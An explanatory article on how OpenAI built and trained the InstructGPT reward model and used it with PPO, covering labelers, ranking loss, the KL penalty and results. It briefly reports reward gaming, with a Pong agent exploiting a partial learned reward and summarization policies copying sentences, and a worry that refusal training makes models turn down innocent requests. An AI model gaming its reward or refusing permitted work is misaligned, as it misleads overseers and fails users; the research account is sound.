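# The reward model in InstructGPT and ChatGPT

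## What a reward model is and why InstructGPT needed one

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs one number, a prediction of how well people would like the reply. Developers train it on human judgments and then use its scores to train a second network, the language model that writes the replies. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a family of language models announced in January 2022. As Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the technique became best known through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released at the end of 2022.

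Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI built the InstructGPT reward model and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

### Predicting text and following instructions

InstructGPT started from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model whose largest version had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in text, mostly from the internet. A model trained this way continues documents, and the most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a French prompt that asks for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, as if continuing a school worksheet, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

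The team chose that prompt to illustrate the behavior, and GPT-3 could manage such tasks if the user worded the prompt carefully. In its announcement of the models, OpenAI suggested that the new training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Much newer models also default to continuing the text before they are tuned for conversation. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it added George W. Bush and then went on to an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009.

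Ouyang and colleagues call the next-word objective "misaligned", meaning that it differs from what users and developers want the model to do, which is to follow instructions helpfully and safely.

One remedy is to pay people to write good answers and train the model to imitate them. OpenAI used this method, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), as the first step. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an OpenAI paper on summarization, describes weaknesses of imitation. The training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce the poor examples in the data along with the good ones.

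Another way is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies, the replies are scored, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Unlike a video game, a written reply doesn't come with a score. Researchers had long scored summaries with ROUGE, a formula that measures overlap with a summary written by a person, but it matches human judgment poorly. Stiennon and colleagues optimized some summaries for ROUGE and others for a learned reward model, and human judges preferred those optimized for the reward model.

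It was hard to find even a flawed formula for scoring replies to the requests that OpenAI's customers were sending, so the scores had to come from people. For example, the prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", which the researchers modeled on real usage, has no reference answer to measure overlap with, and two excellent replies might share hardly a phrase. The labelers, contractors whom OpenAI paid to write and judge replies, classed about 57% of customer prompts as open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% as classification or question answering, where automatic scoring works best.

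### Why people compare replies, and how a model takes over

People are far too slow to score every reply that reinforcement learning needs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) started from this problem, because their systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to judge. They collected a modest number of human judgments, trained a network to predict them, and used its predictions for the rest. They estimated that this cut the human effort by a factor of roughly a thousand. The gap is similarly large for text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) got good results on writing style from 5,000 human judgments, while reinforcement learning used two million samples.

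People can be asked to write ideal replies or to judge existing ones, and judging usually takes less time and skill. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, explicitly assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They concede that this assumption fails for a bare yes-or-no question, where checking the answer is about as hard as finding it, but argue that it holds again if the user also wants an explanation.

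People can judge by giving a score or making a comparison. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores. In early trials, Ziegler and colleagues also found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for a number.

Evidence from other work is less one-sided. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested both grading and comparison on machine translation. Sixteen people graded translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen chose the better of two. The people who compared translations found their task slightly easier, but agreement among raters was almost the same, at 0.24 for pairs and 0.23 for grades on a measure where 1 is perfect. Rescaling each person's grades to a common average and spread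 raised agreement on grades to 0.28, and a model trained on the rescaled grades predicted translation quality better than one trained on the pairs.

A newer study of aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), favors comparisons, and its figures help explain the disagreement. Annotators who graded used the scale in very different ways. One gave the highest or lowest mark 10% of the time, another 81%. Comparisons avoid this problem because they need no shared scale, but rescaling the grades afterwards, as Kreutzer and colleagues did, also removes some of it. Comparisons therefore look like a sensible practical choice and not much more than that. OpenAI's labelers both ranked the replies and graded each one from 1 to 7, though only the rankings trained the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues write that comparisons may not be the most efficient signal, and mention edits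 and written critiques as alternatives.

The reward model is a network that learns from comparisons, but it can score a single reply. During training it gives each reply in a pair a number, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that the reply people preferred tends to get the higher number. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. A single rating means little by itself, but every player has one, so any two players can be compared even if they have never met. Similarly, a trained reward model can score replies that no person has read, and can do so millions of times.

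The reward model's score is still a prediction. In its 2020 account of the summarization project, OpenAI called the model "only a proxy for human preferences" because it had learned from a small number of comparisons within a narrow range of summaries.

### One prompt through the three steps

Ouyang and colleagues describe their method in three steps, and the career prompt can serve to illustrate them.

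*Demonstrations.* A labeler reads the prompt and writes five ideas, as a good assistant would. OpenAI gathered about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting SFT model already tends to answer a request instead of extending it.

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the model can write several different replies to the same prompt. If the user asks for a list of five ideas, one reply might offer only four, while another might be complete but vague. A labeler ranks the replies from best to worst, with ties where two seem equally good. OpenAI trained the reward model on many such rankings to predict which of two replies a labeler would prefer.

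In reinforcement learning, the prompt comes up again, this time without a labeler. The language model being trained, called the policy, starts as a copy of a supervised model. It writes a new list, and the reward model gives the whole list a single number. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable, and the process repeats with the next prompt.

The algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), raises the probability of word choices that earned more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that earned less. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clipping rule that removes the incentive to move a probability too far from its previous value in one update. OpenAI also subtracted from the reward a KL penalty that grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of the SFT model.

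OpenAI assembled a different dataset for each step, so a customer's prompt did not have to go through every step. The dataset for reinforcement learning had about 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels. The team could also repeat the last two steps by ranking replies from the improved policy and training a new reward model on those rankings. They did a little of this, but most of the rankings covered replies from supervised models.

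### The idea and its names before InstructGPT

None of this was new in 2022. OpenAI called RLHF "an existing technique" when it announced InstructGPT. The kind of thing people judged had changed over the preceding five years, and the vocabulary had also changed, though less consistently.

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, also credited the basic approach to earlier research on learning rewards from human feedback in much simpler settings. They tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. With 700 such choices, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. With 900 choices, which took less than an hour to make, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behavior nobody had a formula for. They usually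 called the learned scorer a "reward predictor" or "reward function", and only occasionally a "reward model".

Christiano and colleagues also ran into a problem that later recurred when the method was applied to language. When they collected all the human choices at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. The learned reward reflected only part of the game, and the agent optimized that part. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

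By late 2018 "reward model" had become the usual term among these researchers. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used it in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, which combined comparisons with expert play and beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. In the same month Leike and colleagues named the broader program "reward modeling". It meant learning a reward function from interaction with the user, then optimizing it with reinforcement learning. They wanted to separate what a system should achieve from how it achieves it. If a trained agent misbehaves, its developers can then check whether the reward model scored the bad behavior highly or the policy failed to earn a high score. They presented the proposal as a research direction with open problems. They also set aside the question of whose preferences should count, which OpenAI later settled in practice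 by hiring about 40 contractors.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the reward model to language in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. It worked well for tasks of style, such as continuing a passage in a cheerful tone, but less well for summaries. Policies trained with 60,000 judgments copied whole sentences from the source, and the team called them "smart copiers". Labelers liked the results, possibly because looking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy.

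Stiennon and colleagues took that as a lesson about working with labelers more than about algorithms. They trained labelers on detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labelers' choices matched the researchers' own. They also moved to larger models in the style of GPT-3. Judges preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

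Anthropic, an AI company that several of these researchers had joined, called the reward model a "preference model." *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used the term for a model that predicts the reward signal for reinforcement learning. It already used the abbreviation RLHF for the method, which it traced to the 2017 work on Atari and robots. In April 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described an assistant trained with a preference model's scores as rewards. In comparing this work with InstructGPT, the paper called OpenAI's reward models preference models too. The two terms are interchangeable in that period. Later usage is sometimes narrower. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a preference model takes two replies together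 and estimates which one wins, while a reward model scores each reply separately.

### What InstructGPT took over and what it added

Ouyang and colleagues say that their method follows the two earlier OpenAI projects on text, but it draws more on the summarization work by Stiennon and colleagues. InstructGPT adopted that project's approach of starting with supervised training, turning a language model into a scorer by having it output a single number, and using PPO with a KL penalty. It also used the reward model to initialize PPO's value function, a network that estimates expected reward, as the summarization project had. Both projects managed their labelers closely and used a shared chat room.

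The initial supervised training was optional. Bai and colleagues used no human demonstrations and considered only collecting feedback, the preference model and reinforcement learning essential.

The biggest change from the summarization project was in the prompts. That project had one task, condensing Reddit posts into summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the researchers could spell out what a good summary was. For InstructGPT, a single reward model had to score stories, rewritten emails, chat, advertisements and answers about code. About four fifths of its training prompts came from customers trying early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website, and labelers wrote the rest. Requests for summaries made up 4.2% of the customer prompts. Labelers now had to read a stranger's request and guess what that person wanted.

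For InstructGPT, OpenAI also had each labeler rank between four and nine replies to a prompt, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had shown labelers two summaries at a time. Ziegler and colleagues had already asked people to pick the best of four, so that reading a prompt once would yield more than one comparison. But picking the best of four gives only three pairwise comparisons, while ranking all four gives six and ranking nine gives 36, if there are no ties.

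## Collecting the rankings and training the 6B reward model

### The labelers and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. Customers' prompts were sometimes toxic, sexual or political, so OpenAI gave candidates a screening test to find labelers who would notice such content. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several replies to real prompts and wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts. They also listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team with broad coverage but could not legally hire by demographic group.

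The researchers had flagged and ranked the same material, and they looked for candidates who agreed with them. They applied soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on both tasks and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, then used their judgment to make the final choice. The rankings therefore probably reflect some of the researchers' preferences.

The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, 26,584 sent by customers and 6,623 written by labelers. OpenAI kept another 17,887 prompts for validation, to check the model on data it had not trained on. No customer had prompts in both sets. OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one customer and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. The median prompt was 64 tokens long.

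Before ranking the replies to a prompt, a labeler also answered yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Each prompt's ranking produced six to 36 pairs of replies, for a total of somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. OpenAI dropped tied pairs before training.

Labelers followed written instructions to favor replies that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful reply answers the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, and does not ramble. A truthful reply corrects a false premise. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, it should point out that she didn't. For borderline cases, the labelers' rule of thumb was to choose the reply they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them.

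These aims can conflict, and OpenAI changed their order during the project. Labelers who produced training data put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because it "really" cared about those. The reward model therefore learned from rankings that favored the more helpful reply over the safer one, and the finished models also tended to put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues write that the models' greatest limitation is perhaps that they usually follow an instruction even if doing so could cause harm. The team left refusals for later work, partly because they worried that a model trained to refuse would also turn down innocent requests.

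### Whose preferences the rankings record

OpenAI sent its roughly 40 labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 answered. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian and about a third as white. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Nearly three quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. The survey gives only a rough picture of the team, because about half didn't answer and each person who did accounts for about five percentage points.

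Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to the preferences of particular people, in this case paid labelers working under OpenAI's instructions. The researchers' own preferences also influenced the data, since they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in the chat room. Customers shaped the data through the prompts they sent, but they were not typical of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. The team does not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

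The labelers also had to guess what the writer of a prompt wanted, because they had not written the prompts and could not see where a customer meant to use the reply. They could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, but they still marked about 8% of the training prompts as ambiguous.

### How often labelers agreed

Training labelers agreed with each other on which reply was better 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. OpenAI also hired held-out labelers from the same suppliers, without screening them, and used none of their judgments for training. These labelers agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time.

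Ouyang and colleagues call these rates "quite high" for such a complex task. They compare them with the earlier summarization project, in which researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time. The comparison is loose because the summarization task was much narrower and the margins are calculated differently. Stiennon and colleagues give one standard error, while the InstructGPT margins are 95% confidence intervals. With a 95% interval, the researchers' figure would be about 73 ± 8%.

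Oddly, the unscreened, held-out labelers agreed more than the screened ones, and the paper does not explain why. The held-out labelers may have had easier comparisons. They worked on evaluations, which often compared a strong model with a weak one, whereas most of the training rankings covered replies from supervised models. Difficulty mattered in the summarization project, where labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time in the worst case, when the least proficient labelers judged the hardest pairs, and about 85% in the best. The gap between the two InstructGPT groups is therefore weak evidence about the screening test.

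To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so it usually could not tell whether other labelers would have agreed. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated judgments would have helped to find the prompts on which people differ. They add that when people differ, the average preference may be the wrong target. For instance, if a text mostly affects a minority group, the views of labelers from that group might deserve more weight.

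There is a reasonable case for collecting only one judgment per comparison. Stiennon and colleagues also mostly did this, to cover more comparisons with the same labor. When they left out the workers who agreed least with others, the reward model did not improve. Even unreliable judgments contain some information, and errors in different directions tend to cancel out over a large dataset.

### The ranking loss

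To turn the rankings into a scorer, OpenAI replaced a language model's last layer, which normally scores every possible next word, with one that produces a single number. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) describes this step in detail, based on a reproduction of the summarization project with open models. The network in that reproduction produces a number at every position in the text, but the score is the number at the marker that ends the reply, when the network has read everything.

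Training adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is high when the scores contradict the labelers. For a single prompt, the loss that Ouyang and colleagues use amounts to

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

Here *s<sub>w</sub>* is the network's score for the reply the labeler preferred, and *s<sub>l</sub>* is its score for the other reply in the pair. The sum runs over all *N* pairs from the prompt, where *N* is *K*(*K* − 1)/2 if the labeler ranked *K* replies. Dividing by *N* keeps a prompt with nine replies from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of this loss over all the prompts.

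The logistic function, *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1.0 means the model predicts that a labeler would choose the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. This way of converting scores into probabilities is called the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's actual choice, so it is near zero when the model was confident and right, and large when it was confident and wrong.

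Suppose a labeler has ranked four replies and the network scores them, from best to worst, 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.8. The results for the six pairs are as follows.

| Pair | Score gap | Predicted chance that the labeler prefers the first | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 0.7 | 67% | 0.40 |
| 1st and 3rd | 1.1 | 75% | 0.29 |
| 1st and 4th | 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 0.4 | 60% | 0.51 |
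| 2nd and 4th | 1.3 | 79% | 0.24 |
| 3rd and 4th | 0.9 | 71% | 0.34 |

The average loss is about 0.32. A network that gave all four replies the same score would have a loss of 0.69. The order is already correct, but training would still widen the gaps between scores, especially between the second and third replies, whose scores are closest. If the labeler had ranked those two the other way round, the loss for that pair would have been 0.91 instead of 0.51.

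A predicted 73% is accurate only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often people choose each reply. Huang and colleagues checked this for their summarization models and found that predictions were more accurate when the reward gap was larger, but the probabilities did not match the observed rates well.

### Why all the pairs from a prompt stay together

When Ouyang and colleagues split the rankings into pairs, shuffled all the pairs and trained the reward model on them in a single pass, the model overfitted. It fitted its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones.

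This happened because the model trained on the same replies repeatedly. If a labeler ranks nine replies, each reply appears in eight pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs through the data, so the network is adjusted to the same reply up to eight separate times. This reward model was unusually sensitive to repetition. Even with the pairs kept together, a second pass through the data made its predictions on the validation prompts clearly worse.

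OpenAI solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. The network scores each of the nine replies once, those nine scores are used to compute the loss for all 36 pairs, and all the pairs contribute to the same adjustment. This also saves computation, because the network would otherwise have to process each reply again for every pair that includes it. Each batch, the group of examples used for one adjustment, had 64 prompts and so at most 64 × 36 = 2,304 pairs. The change improved both accuracy and loss on the validation data.

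### Size, starting point and settings

OpenAI trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable, which mattered because OpenAI also initialized PPO's value function from the reward model. A reward model and value function of that size would also have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. In early experiments, the 6B reward models trained reliably and produced equally good policies.

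Using a 6B reward model may have reduced accuracy. In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of up to 13 billion parameters, and each doubling of model size added about 1.8 percentage points of validation accuracy. Doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 points. OpenAI's early experiments suggest that any loss of accuracy made little difference to the policies.

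Ouyang and colleagues describe the starting model in three ways. They say in the main text of the preprint that they began with the SFT model, and in the main text of the conference version that they fine-tuned GPT-3. In Appendix C.2 of the preprint, they say that the final reward model started from a 6B GPT-3 that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on nine public datasets, mostly of question answering and reading comprehension. They chose this model "mostly" for historical reasons. The appendix is probably the best guide, because it describes the final model specifically. The choice seems to have mattered little, since the team got similar results from all three starting points.

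OpenAI went through the training set once, in batches of 64 prompts, which comes to about 520 adjustments to the model. The number of passes mattered a great deal, but results were similar with changes of up to 50% in the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.

The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score in the example above would leave the loss at 0.32. After training, OpenAI added a constant to the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. A positive score then means that the model rates a reply above the average demonstration.

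### Testing the model on other labelers

To test whether a reward model learns the habits of the particular people who trained it, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data. They trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each group once. The models correctly predicted 72.4 ± 0.4% of the choices made by labelers in the groups they had trained on, and 69.6 ± 0.9% of the choices made by the group left out. These figures follow the main text. Appendix E.2 swaps them, which looks like a mistake, since it would mean that the models predicted new labelers' choices better than those of the labelers they had trained on.

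A drop of less than three points suggests that the models mostly learned preferences that the labelers shared. But everyone in the test had passed the same screening and worked under the same instructions, so the result is much weaker evidence about users in general than about new labelers of the same kind.

### Is 72% a ceiling?

The accuracy of 72.4% is close to the 72.6% rate at which training labelers agreed with each other, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model had nothing left to learn. Some researchers do see such agreement as a limit for models trained on their own data. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats that rate as a "practical upper bound" for models trained on the judgments.

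A model that predicts what most people would choose can agree with a labeler more often than another labeler does. Suppose, for illustration, that each labeler independently matches the majority view on 84% of comparisons. Two labelers agree when both match the majority (0.84 × 0.84, or about 71%) or when both depart from it (0.16 × 0.16, or about 3%). They therefore agree about 73% of the time, close to the rate OpenAI measured. A perfect predictor of the majority would match a single labeler 84% of the time, so a model at 72% would still have room to improve.

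The illustration assumes that disagreement is spread evenly over all comparisons. At the other extreme, labelers might all agree on 46% of comparisons and split 50–50 on the rest. Two labelers would still agree 73% of the time, but no model could predict their choices more than 73% of the time, because the divided comparisons have no majority to predict. A 73% agreement rate is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 73% to 84%.

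Evidence from the summarization project points toward the upper end. Stiennon and colleagues found that single labelers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and that the most common choice among three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. The rate would have risen to about 78% if the disagreement had been spread evenly across comparisons, and not at all if it had all come from comparisons on which people were evenly split. So, at least for summaries, people shared a view that single judgments partly hid. InstructGPT's prompts were far more varied, and people may have been really divided on more of them.

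In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, the reward model's accuracy varied with how labelers had rated each choice. Labelers in the summarization project had used a nine-point scale, which seems to run from certainty about one summary to certainty about the other. The largest reproduced model, with 6.9 billion parameters, predicted about 80% and 77% of the choices at the two ends, but only 58% to 59% of those next to the middle. Huang and colleagues read the low end as low confidence and found the accuracy there surprising. If both ends mean high confidence, the accuracy is unsurprising, because the model did worst on the pairs that people also found close.

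### When disagreement is not error

These calculations treat the majority view as the right answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of replies. After setting aside ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators favored opposite replies in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In the samples of these pairs they examined by hand, the most common cause was differing views on how long and detailed a reply should be, which played a part in about 40% of the disagreements. Around 20% involved a prompt with more than one sensible reading. Errors in the replies played a part in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other.

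*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some annotators may have no real preference between two responses and choose only because the task requires an answer. More labels would not reveal a hidden majority in such cases.

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on these datasets, some with the Bradley-Terry loss that OpenAI had used. The models gave pairs on which people disagreed about as large a score gap as pairs on which they agreed, even when the researchers trained on every individual judgment and not only on the majority's choice. The loss alone does not explain this, because for an evenly divided pair it is lowest when the gap is zero. But each pair has only a few judgments, so a model has to generalize from other pairs, and these models apparently did not learn to recognize the divisive ones. InstructGPT's reward model was trained with the same kind of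 loss and usually a single judgment per pair, so it probably had the same weakness.

A policy trained on such scores learns to satisfy one side on questions where people disagree. To address this, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. These models were better at distinguishing pairs of replies that annotators disagreed about from pairs they agreed on, and could still predict which reply annotators preferred.

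## Optimizing the language model against the reward model

Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning for the last step of training. In each short episode, the policy gets a random customer prompt and writes a reply, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends.

The policy started from a different SFT model than the paper's SFT baseline. The baseline was trained for 16 passes through the labelers' demonstrations, while the starting model was trained for only two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in because that mixture helped the later reinforcement learning.

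### The objective

Training adjusts the policy to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$E_{(x,y)\sim \pi^{\text{RL}}}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

- *E* is an average. Inside the first pair of brackets, *x* is a customer's prompt and *y* is a reply that the policy has just written.
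- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for that reply.
- *π*<sup>RL</sup>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy writes this reply to this prompt, and *π*<sup>SFT</sup>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the starting model would have written it.
- *β* sets the strength of the KL penalty.
- *D*<sub>pretrain</sub> is the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. In the last term *x* is a passage of that text, and the term rewards the policy for still predicting it well.
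- *γ* sets the weight of this pretraining term. At *γ* = 0 the method is plain PPO. With the term switched on, OpenAI calls it PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally means the PPO-ptx models.

The logarithm in the penalty is zero when the policy and the starting model are equally likely to write the reply, and positive when the policy is more likely to write it. Its average over the policy's replies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

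Stiennon and colleagues, whose penalty InstructGPT copied, used it to encourage the policy to keep trying varied replies instead of settling on one kind, and to keep those replies similar to the ones the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is still typical of RLHF, and the reward model's score is usually given at the end of the reply, while the penalty is spread over the individual tokens.

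### A worked example

Suppose the policy could write either of two replies to the same prompt. The reward model scores reply A 2.5 and reply B 1.8. The log-probability ratio is 50 for reply A and 10 for reply B. If reply A is 100 tokens long, a ratio of 50 means that the policy makes each token about 1.65 times as probable as the starting model did, on average.

| *β* | Reply A: 2.5 − 50*β* | Reply B: 1.8 − 10*β* | Higher reward |
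|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | A |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.7 | A |
| 0.02 | 1.5 | 1.6 | B |
| 2 | −97.5 | −18.2 | B |

At *β* = 0.02, the value OpenAI used, reply B narrowly beats reply A. Without the penalty, A would win easily, and training would push the policy toward replies like it. At *β* = 2, the reward model's score hardly matters, and a reply that the policy and the starting model were equally likely to write would beat both A and B even if it scored −10.

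### What the value function does

Reply B's net reward of 1.6 may be good for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. PPO therefore uses a value function to estimate the reward the policy usually gets. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the value as the expected reward, including the penalty, and the advantage as the actual reward minus the value. If the value is 1.2, reply B has an advantage of 0.4, and PPO makes it more probable. If the value is 2.0, the advantage is −0.4, and PPO makes the reply less probable.

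The reward model was a sensible starting point for the value function because its scores were already on the right scale. Stiennon and colleagues had used separate networks for the value function and the policy, since early updates to the value function could damage the policy if they shared a network.

### Settings

Ouyang and colleagues trained every policy for 256,000 episodes, so each of the roughly 31,000 prompts came up about eight times. The policy generated 512 replies per batch. PPO's clipping limit was 0.2, or about a 20% change in a token's probability per update. For every episode, the policy also trained on eight pretraining examples, which doubled the training time.

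OpenAI used the same 6B reward model and a 6B value function for every policy, which made it easier to see the effect of policy size. Training the 175B PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 4.9 for the 175B SFT model and 3,640 for GPT-3.

OpenAI trained the models it deployed to customers on the same human feedback as the models in the paper, but with a "slightly different training method", according to its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

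### Tuning the penalty and the pretraining term

To choose *β*, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies at different values and had people rate the replies from 1 to 7. Ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02. They were poor at 0, which doesn't limit how far the policy moves from the SFT model, and at 2, which keeps the policy close to it.

The pretraining term was added because plain PPO made the models worse at several public tests of language skills, a loss that OpenAI calls an "alignment tax". OpenAI also tried to reduce this loss with a stronger KL penalty, which holds the policy closer to where it began. On the 1.3B model, with GPT-3 as the reference, it raised *β* to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. Scores on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP, never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply.

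Pretraining updates worked better. On the 1.3B model, a *γ* of 20 or more recovered the losses on those two tests, and 27.8 seemed to work at every model size. It cost some reward, but human ratings hardly changed. For the 175B models the repair was less complete. These are their scores when the prompt contains no worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
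| SQuADv2 (reading, F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic, F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending, accuracy) | 78.1% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 80.7% |

PPO-ptx recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it recovered very little on DROP. The SFT baseline is almost as weak on DROP as the PPO model, which suggests that much of the loss there came from imitating demonstrations and not from the reward model. With worked examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx came much closer to GPT-3 on DROP, scoring 33.3 against 35.3.

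### What labelers thought of the result

Labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT model's replies to GPT-3's 85 ± 3% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. Held-out labelers had similar preferences. In early 2022, this was strong evidence that training on human feedback could improve a model for customers more than making it much larger.

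The other improvements were less consistent. On tasks where the reply should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but about the same number without that request. On two tests of social bias, it did no better than GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers clearly preferred the PPO models to SFT, SFT to GPT-3 with a good prompt, and prompted GPT-3 to plain GPT-3. Labelers chose InstructGPT over the 175B SFT baseline 73.4 ± 2% of the time. SFT therefore accounts for part of the gain over GPT-3, and the reward model and PPO added a good deal more. This split is approximate because PPO started from a different SFT model than the baseline.

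On facts, the picture is stranger. With its announcement, OpenAI published these results, which combine the three model sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

The SFT models made up facts less than half as often as InstructGPT. The reduction that OpenAI reported relative to GPT-3 therefore seems to come from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning apparently reversed part of it. The SFT models may have made up fewer facts because they learned to write short replies, which leave less room for invention. Half of the demonstrations for labeler-written prompts were 18 tokens or shorter. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, all of the improvement came after SFT.

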